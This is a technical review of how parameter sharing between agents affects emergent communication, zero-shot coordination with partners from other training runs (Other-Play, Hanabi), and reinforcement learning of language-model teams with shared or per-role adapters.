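Reviewers of this research have focused on role-switching and differences between agents. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022) examines why groups of neural networks do not reproduce what happens in human groups, and proposes that the usual split into speakers and listeners is part of the reason. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) reports that larger populations create more systematic codes when their agents vary or can both speak and listen. Neither explanation includes weight sharing between agents.

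None of the six studies above followed up the comparison that Foerster and colleagues ran in 2016 by training the same population once with a shared network and once with separate ones. Their agents all had separate weights, partly because the researchers wanted to model how people come to share a language. The Speaker-Listener benchmark results do compare the two arrangements, but the agents in that task have fixed roles, so the scores cannot show whether agents settle on a common code.

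The missing experiment would take little compute. It would add two conditions to the two-agent version of Graesser and colleagues' caption game, one with a shared network that receives an agent index and one with a shared network that doesn't. The network without an index should understand its own copy, because it has only ever trained with copies of itself. The network with an index might use a single code, because one is easier to learn, or it might develop a private code for each index, in which case two copies that both receive index 1 would fail to understand each other.

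Agents sometimes do better with different codes. In *Learning to cooperate* (2020), separate senders each sent a message to help a receiver reach a goal. In one environment, the first sender's message indicated whether the goal was up or down and the second's whether it was left or right, so the two bits together distinguished four regions. Two copies of a deterministic network without an index would send the same bit, as in the XOR game, and the receiver could distinguish only two regions.

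### Partners from another training run

The experiments so far paired agents with partners from their own population. Cross-play, a harder test, pairs agents from separate training runs, often with poor results. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a small game to explain why.

Two players each choose one of ten levers without talking. They earn 1 point if they choose the same lever, or 0.9 if it is one particular lever, and nothing if they choose different levers. During training, one network controls both players, which is parameter sharing without an index. An untrained network picks each lever about a tenth of the time, but its random starting weights might make it pick lever 3 slightly more often, say 12% of the time. Choosing lever 3 then earns 0.12 points on average and choosing any other lever earns 0.10 or less, so training raises the probability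 of lever 3, which raises its average reward further. The network ends up always choosing lever 3 and earning 1 point.

Another run with different random weights may settle on lever 7. Two networks from separate runs choose the same one of the nine full-value levers only a ninth of the time, so they earn 0.11 on average. A network that chose the 0.9 lever would earn 0.9 with any partner that reasoned the same way. Ordinary training never finds this solution, because a team that trains together can always earn more by settling on a full-value lever.

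Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues propose, stops a team from relying on accidental choices. It needs a list of the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling states and actions that leave the rules unchanged. In each training episode, each player sees the game under its own random relabelling. One player's lever 3 may be the other's lever 7, so choosing any of the nine equal levers earns 1/9 on average, while the 0.9 lever stays recognizable and earns 0.9. In 30 runs of the lever game, agents trained with Other-Play settled on the 0.9 lever and kept coordinating with partners from other runs. Agents trained the ordinary way earned 1 point in training but failed with partners from other runs.

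### Hanabi with partners from other runs

Hu and colleagues then tested Other-Play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players try to build five stacks in order, one for each color, and can score up to 25 points. They can use a limited number of hints to point out, for example, all the blue cards in a partner's hand. They can also use hints as a secret code. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that means the partner should play the leftmost card, whatever its color.

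Swapping the colors leaves the rules of Hanabi unchanged, so Hu and colleagues used color swaps as the symmetries for Other-Play. They added Other-Play to SAD, a strong learning method for Hanabi, and to a version of SAD with an auxiliary task (AUX), predicting whether each of the agent's own cards is playable. For each method they trained 12 networks, with three random seeds for each of four architectures, and had every pair play 10,000 games.

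| Method | Score with training partner | Score with partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with AUX | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with AUX and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good when tested only with the partners they trained with. With unfamiliar partners, plain SAD got about a tenth of its usual score. In one case, a network used a hint about the fifth color to tell its partner to discard its first card, while a network from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

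The extra prediction exercise raised the cross-play score by more than Other-Play did on its own. The exercise, which doesn't involve symmetry, pushes networks to act on what the hints literally reveal, and that is the same in every run. Other-Play also doesn't rule out some arbitrary codes. A network can still use a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", since this code still works when the colors are swapped, and Hu and colleagues found a network that did so.

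They also report that training a population of agents did not produce high cross-play scores in Hanabi. This is unsurprising given the lever game, where ten agents that play with one another will agree on a lever, but the next population may agree on a different one. Training in larger groups can remove private codes within a run, but the group's common code can still be arbitrary.

Hu and colleagues ran a trial with 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with the best Other-Play network and one with a strong network trained without Other-Play. They scored 15.75 on average with the first network and 9.15 with the second. Both networks were tested on the same 20 decks, and players scored higher with the Other-Play network on 15 decks, lower on three and the same on two. The trial tested only one network of each kind, so it is better evidence about those two networks than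 about the methods.

The advantage shrinks with more players. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play networks scored 23.98 with their training partners but 17.36 with partners from other training runs. The paper's own method, whose first stage avoids conventions, scored 20.52 with training partners and 20.41 with partners from other runs.

### Agreeing on a code during the encounter

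Other-Play cannot fix the locked-door code. If the two signals are interchangeable, relabelling turns a 1 from the sender into a 0 half the time, so the receiver learns nothing from the signal and is right only half the time. Hanabi agents avoid this problem because hints have a literal meaning. Agents whose signals have no literal meaning need some other way to establish a code.

One way to help separately trained agents understand each other is to keep training them together. Graesser and colleagues trained two communities of ten agents separately, then let some agents from each play with agents from the other. After 200,000 more plays, agents from different communities that had never played together succeeded 66% of the time if games between communities were twice as frequent as games within them, and 52% if they were half as frequent. When one community was larger, both ended up with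 a code close to the larger one's.

In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, Cope and Schoots (2021) instead trained two agents, a teacher and a student, to set up a code within a single game. Both see three objects one at a time, and the teacher sends one of five signals with each. The teacher then sees one of the objects again, hidden from the student, and sends a signal that the student must use to identify it. One network plays both roles during training, so the two agents share all their weights.

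Without further changes, the networks ignored the naming phase and memorized a fixed code. Five signals can give three objects different names in 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways, so two runs rarely choose the same code. The networks were 100% accurate when paired with themselves but only 39% accurate with networks from other runs, where guessing would give 33%.

Cope and Schoots then scrambled the channel. In one version, called channel permutation, they drew a random relabelling of the five signals for each game and applied it to everything the teacher sent. The student received a different code in every game and could succeed only by learning it from the three examples. Accuracy with strangers rose to 96%, averaged over 30 encounters between six networks. The teacher could keep using the same code in every game.

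In another version, the channel replaced some of the teacher's signals at random, and the teacher had to notice which signal the student had received and use that one at the end. When the channel replaced signals with a probability of 0.3, accuracy with strangers was 98%, though this figure comes from only six encounters. This version also needed extra training objectives that rewarded agents for following the code set up in the game. When the channel replaced every signal, accuracy fell to 49%, because the teacher never had to learn to choose distinct signals.

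These tests are small. Three objects fit into a short naming phase, but a robot fleet with hundreds of things to report could not name them all before starting work. Still, the results show that one shared network can learn how to agree on a code, and can do so with a network it was not trained with.

### Shared weights and joint training

The population experiments suggest that agents fail with strangers because of joint training rather than weight sharing, although most of the networks that failed in Hanabi and in the naming game had trained against their own copies. Graesser and colleagues trained pairs of agents with separate weights, and each agent still developed a code that only its partner could read. In Michel and colleagues' standard training, networks with separate weights understood their neighbors but hardly any agents elsewhere in the same ring.

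In theory, the lever game gives the same result. Suppose two agents have separate networks and agent 2 slightly favors lever 3. Lever 3 then gives agent 1 the most reward on average, so agent 1 comes to favor it too, and the pair settles on it just as a shared network would. The choice is arbitrary because each agent learns from the other's accidental preferences, which also happens when their weights are separate. Sharing weights doesn't prevent agents from coordinating with strangers, since Cope and Schoots's best networks shared weights between teacher and student.

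Copies of one network that receive no agent index all use the same code, so if one robot in a fleet breaks down, any other copy can replace it. In a pair with separate networks and private codes, a copy of agent 1 cannot replace agent 2. Neither kind of team can be expected to understand a robot from another manufacturer, a problem Hu and colleagues illustrate with self-driving cars from different firms.

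None of these studies measured whether sharing also changes how much the codes from separate runs differ. Sharing might make them differ less, because a shared network has fewer weights in which chance differences can accumulate. Hu and colleagues did find that their simplest networks, trained with Other-Play, coordinated almost perfectly across runs, and that cross-play scores dropped as the networks became more complicated. But sharing might also make the codes differ more, if a shared network settles on a code sooner, while its random starting weights still have the most influence. Training a dozen Hanabi teams with separate networks and comparing their cross-play scores with those of the dozen that shared networks would show which effect is larger.

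## Language-model teams trained with one model or several

Researchers now run similar comparisons on teams of language models. Copies of one pretrained model take different roles, such as coder and tester or searcher and writer, and learn together by reinforcement learning. The copies either share one set of weights or use a separate set for each role.

### Role prompts and adapters

In a team that shares one model, each call includes a role prompt, such as an instruction to write unit tests. The role prompt serves the same purpose as the agent index. In *Visual Para-Thinker++* (2026), one model answers questions about images by acting as a main agent, several workers and a summary agent. Short markers set its role, and each worker's marker includes a number so that the workers specialise.

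Role prompts give even a fully shared team some division of labour from the start, because a pretrained model already behaves differently when asked for tests than when asked for a program. A one-hot index such as 0, 1, 0, 0 has no learned meaning for an untrained network, so training has to attach a behavior to it.

Training several complete language models is expensive, so many teams train adapters instead. An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to each large one. For a frozen matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights (16.8 million), a rank-64 adapter has one matrix of 4,096 × 64 and one of 64 × 4,096, for a total of 524,288 trainable weights, or about 3% of the original number. A team can use one adapter for all roles or a different one for each, and the frozen weights are shared either way.

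Most of the studies below train with GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training raises the probability of attempts that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others. If two of eight attempts are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58.

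When one model plays several roles, researchers usually still compare each attempt only with others in the same role, because average scores can differ between roles. Suppose coders average 0.2 and testers average 0.8. A score of 0.4 is twice the average for a coder, but it would count as a failure against the pooled average of 0.5.

### Coder and tester, reasoner and tool user

In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two-agent teams with either one shared policy or a separate policy for each role, starting from Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. In the coding tasks, a tester writes unit tests and a coder writes the program, and they revise their work for up to four turns. Both receive a team reward for the final program and an individual reward. The coder's individual reward depends on how many reference tests its program passes, and the tester's depends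 on whether a known correct solution passes its tests. In the mathematics tasks, one agent reasons in text and the other writes and runs code.

The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | 1.7B, shared | 1.7B, one per role | 8B, shared | 8B, one per role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 20.9 | 24.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| APPS (code) | 17.6 | 18.6 | 45.8 | 46.5 |
| CodeContests (code) | 4.8 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
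| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 16.7 | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 16.7 | 18.3 | 35.2 | 40.0 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 39.6 | 35.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |
| Sudoku | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | 10.0 | 11.5 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Plan-Path (route planning) | 96.0 | 97.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |

Separate policies scored higher in 12 of the 18 comparisons, shared policies scored higher in four, and two were ties. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the better choice depends on the task. Coding and testing are distinct skills, so each role gains from training only on its own data. The mathematics roles overlap, so the tool user can learn from the reasoner's data.

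The results at 8 billion parameters don't fit this explanation well. The largest gains from separate policies were in mathematics, with 7 points on AIME 2024 and 5 on AIME 2025, while the average gain in coding was about 1 point. The AIME results are noisy because each year has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. At 1.7 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues report an average coding gain of 3.05 points, but that average covers only LiveCodeBench and CodeContests. Including APPS lowers it to 2.4.

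They also swapped the two separately trained policies in Plan-Path, so that each played the other's role. Accuracy fell from 96% to 6%, below the untrained team's 10%, so the two policies had clearly become different. But a single shared policy also reached 96%, which means that learning both roles well did not require separate weights.

### Three workflows with one adapter or several

The largest direct comparison is the 2026 study by Zeng and colleagues, who trained 36 teams on mathematics and code problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They used three workflows:

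- **Eval-Opt.** A generator answers, and an evaluator either accepts the answer or sends it back with criticism.
- **Voting.** Three voters answer independently, and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers.
- **Orch-Workers.** An orchestrator writes a plan, three workers write solutions, and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

Every role earns the same reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The teams with separate policies have one adapter per role type, so the three identical voters share an adapter in both arrangements. The study therefore tests whether different roles should share weights, but assumes that identical agents should.

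The table shows the Voting teams' highest accuracy, in percent, in the first 300 training steps. The last column is for a single model that was trained alone with the same method and answers once.

| Task and model size | One shared adapter | One adapter per role | One model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 0.6B | 28.3 | 28.5 | 31.4 |
| Mathematics, 1.7B | 46.5 | 50.9 | 49.9 |
| Mathematics, 4B | 59.4 | 68.2 | 66.6 |
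| Code, 0.6B | 11.7 | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| Code, 1.7B | 16.7 | 18.9 | 19.4 |
| Code, 4B | 29.7 | 32.2 | 33.3 |

Zeng and colleagues treat differences under 2 points as ties. Across all three workflows, teams with separate adapters learned faster in nearly every pair and reached a higher peak in most pairs.

They trace much of the shared teams' slowness to how training averages the loss. It averages first over the tokens (the word fragments a model writes) in each output, then over outputs, so a short verdict counts as much as a long solution. A short output can change the weights more than a long one, because less of its gradient cancels out in the average. If the gradients from different tokens pointed in unrelated directions, the average over a 30-token verdict would be 0.18 times as long as one token's gradient, and over a 3,000-token solution, 0.018 times. In the mathematics tasks, the role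 that gives the final verdict contributed well over its proportional share of the shared gradient, and the roles that solve the problems learned slowly. In the code tasks, where the roles' outputs are closer in length, the shares were nearly even.

In mathematics, the Voting and Orch-Workers teams that used separate adapters with the two larger models declined after their peak. Each of the three voters supplies a full batch of data, so the adapter they share takes three optimizer steps in every training step, while the aggregator's takes one. The voters' adapter drifted, and their answers became more random and less accurate. Merging the three steps into one delayed the decline without slowing learning.

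Rebalancing the gradient towards the voters sped up the shared adapter's learning in the run described earlier, but that adapter also declined after its peak. Slow learning may therefore have protected the other shared teams from a similar decline, though most of those runs stopped too soon after their peak to tell.

Each team trained only once. The separate teams had two or three times as many trainable weights, because every adapter had rank 64. The researchers also did not give the arrangements equal computation.

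A model trained alone can play every role in a team. When Zeng and colleagues put copies of such a 4-billion-parameter model into the Voting workflow for mathematics, they scored about 71%, more than both teams that had trained together. Only Eval-Opt with separate adapters beat this baseline, in mathematics at all three model sizes and in code at the two smaller ones.

### Searcher and writer

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) studies a team that uses Wikipedia to answer questions. A searcher looks up documents in up to four rounds, and a generator writes the answer. During training, the generator may reply that the evidence is insufficient. The searcher earns a reward only if its documents are sufficient and the generator chooses to answer.

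The shared team had one adapter of rank 64 and the other team had two dedicated adapters of rank 32, so both had the same number of trainable weights. Both trained for 500 steps. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training, but the dedicated adapters then overtook it and the gap kept growing. Averaged over seven sets of test questions, the dedicated adapters gave exactly the right answer 46.6% of the time and the shared one 45.2%. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the figures were 39.8% and 38.5%. The dedicated adapters did better on six of the seven sets with each model.

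Park and colleagues suggest that sharing initially helps the roles learn from each other, but that their different goals later interfere. However, with Qwen3, the shared adapter's learning rate was five times the dedicated searcher's, which could by itself produce faster early improvement and worse final performance. Testing each arrangement at several learning rates would distinguish between the two explanations.

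Training all of a model's weights mattered more than the choice between adapters. Park and colleagues' main system, one fully trained model that plays both roles, scored 47.2% with Qwen3 and 42.3% with Qwen2.5, higher than the dedicated adapters in both cases. They did not train two full models.

In *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a team sharing one model had no early advantage over a team with four. Both teams answered questions that require facts from several documents, and both divided the work into five roles, including planning, searching and summarizing. Each model had 3 billion parameters, and in the four-model team, planning and answering shared one. Both teams began at about 0.20 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. The four-model team improved slightly faster and reached 0.529 by step 1,350, while the shared model reached 0.522 by step 1,400. The shared model thus did nearly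 as well with a quarter of the weights, although each arrangement ran only once.

### Agents with the same job

Identical agents are a harder case because no role prompt distinguishes them. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, trained language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters in grid games. In one game, Cleanup, some agents must clean a river while others collect apples. Agents with private adapters split into cleaners and eaters without role labels, whereas a team with a single shared adapter drifted towards identical behavior. Mao and Perrault attribute this drift to the averaging of conflicting gradients.

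However, private adapters did not guarantee cooperation. In one kitchen layout of the game Overcooked, a team earned a high reward because one agent did all the work while the other idled. Sunehag and colleagues saw a similar "lazy agent" in small separate networks. The agents in Overcooked worked together only in a layout where neither could finish a dish alone.

Sharing parameters may not always prevent a division of labour. *Avalon-M1* (2026), in which language-model agents learn their roles from one collective reward, cites an earlier hide-and-seek experiment whose agents shared policy parameters and still divided the work. *ExRole* (2026) derives roles from records of earlier teamwork, and each role activates different parts of one shared adapter. Kaleidoscope and Prism use similar masks, but select them by the agent's number rather than its role.

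### The capacity argument

Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, estimate how many training samples a language-model team needs to come within a chosen distance of its best policy. The estimate grows with the size of the set of joint policies the team could learn. In an appendix, they say that sharing parameters "can only reduce the effective capacity" of this set, and conclude that sharing makes learning more efficient.

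A team with separate adapters, each the same size as a single shared one, can do anything it could do with the shared adapter, because the separate adapters can all have the same weights. The reverse isn't true, so sharing limits what the team can do.

How much a shared adapter saves depends on the task. If later roles build on the work of earlier ones, the estimate for K roles is roughly proportional to K² times the total number of dimensions that training can adjust. With two roles and 1,000 dimensions per adapter, that is 4 × 2,000 = 8,000 units for separate adapters and 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 for a shared one. If the roles' tasks are independent, the estimate depends only on the largest adapter. Sharing does not lower it in this example, because the shared adapter is the same size as each separate one, although Su and Wu write that sharing lowers this estimate too.

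The remark leaves out how good the best policy in the smaller set is. The estimate describes how quickly a team approaches the best policy available to it, which may be poor, as it is in the XOR game when agents share a policy without an agent index. Role prompts help, as an index does, but one adapter still has to hold every role's behavior.

It also leaves out the training process. Su and Wu assume that training finds the policy that scores best on the samples, and they acknowledge that their theory does not model how an algorithm finds it. The shared teams in the workflow study learned slowly because of how training divided the gradient between roles, which the theory does not describe. Su and Wu's experiments compare one agent with several separate agents, so they do not test the remark about sharing.

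The argument doesn't apply to Park and colleagues' comparison, because neither setup's set of possible policies contains the other's. A shared adapter of rank 64 can make changes to the model that no adapter of rank 32 can, while two adapters of rank 32 can treat the roles differently in ways that one adapter cannot.

### Differences from small networks

Small shared networks often learned faster than separate ones but fell behind when the task required specialisation. The language-model results fit the second finding better than the first. Separate policies usually finished or peaked higher, though often by only a point or two. Of the three studies that compare learning speed, only Park and colleagues' found a faster start with sharing.

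One reason may be that agents in most of these teams have different roles. The closest parallel among small networks is a mixed team with one network per group of similar agents, as in SePS. In Zeng and colleagues' separate arrangement, all the voters likewise share one adapter and the aggregator has another. Pooling data helps most when agents have the same job, and the voters in that study already pool theirs.

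Pretraining probably reduces the benefit of sharing further. The roles need much of the same knowledge, such as grammar, arithmetic and the rules of a programming language, but the model learned most of it before the team began to train. Language-model agents with separate adapters start from the same weights and continue to share the frozen ones, so this setup is closer to partial sharing than to separate networks.

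Language-model agents also already know a common language, whether or not they share weights, so they don't need to invent a protocol. For example, a coder can understand a tester's report that the code crashes on an empty list. In Foerster et al. (2016), by contrast, the agents had to learn what a signal meant, and parameter sharing helped them agree.

Agents can still develop private conventions on top of that language. In the Eval-Opt workflow, which limits each mathematics answer to 5,120 tokens, the generator learned to finish its first attempt mainly when the answer was likely to be right. The evaluator learned to send unfinished attempts back for the generator to complete on a later turn, so an unfinished answer in effect became a request to continue. This convention is easy to copy, since with the two larger models, a fixed rule that retried every unfinished answer did about as well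 as the trained evaluator. A partner that treated unfinished answers as final would work poorly with this generator.

None of these studies paired agents from separate training runs, as researchers did with Hanabi players. The test would take little compute because the trained models already exist. Researchers could pair the coder from one run with the tester from another and measure how much accuracy falls, first for runs with a shared model and then for runs with one model per role.
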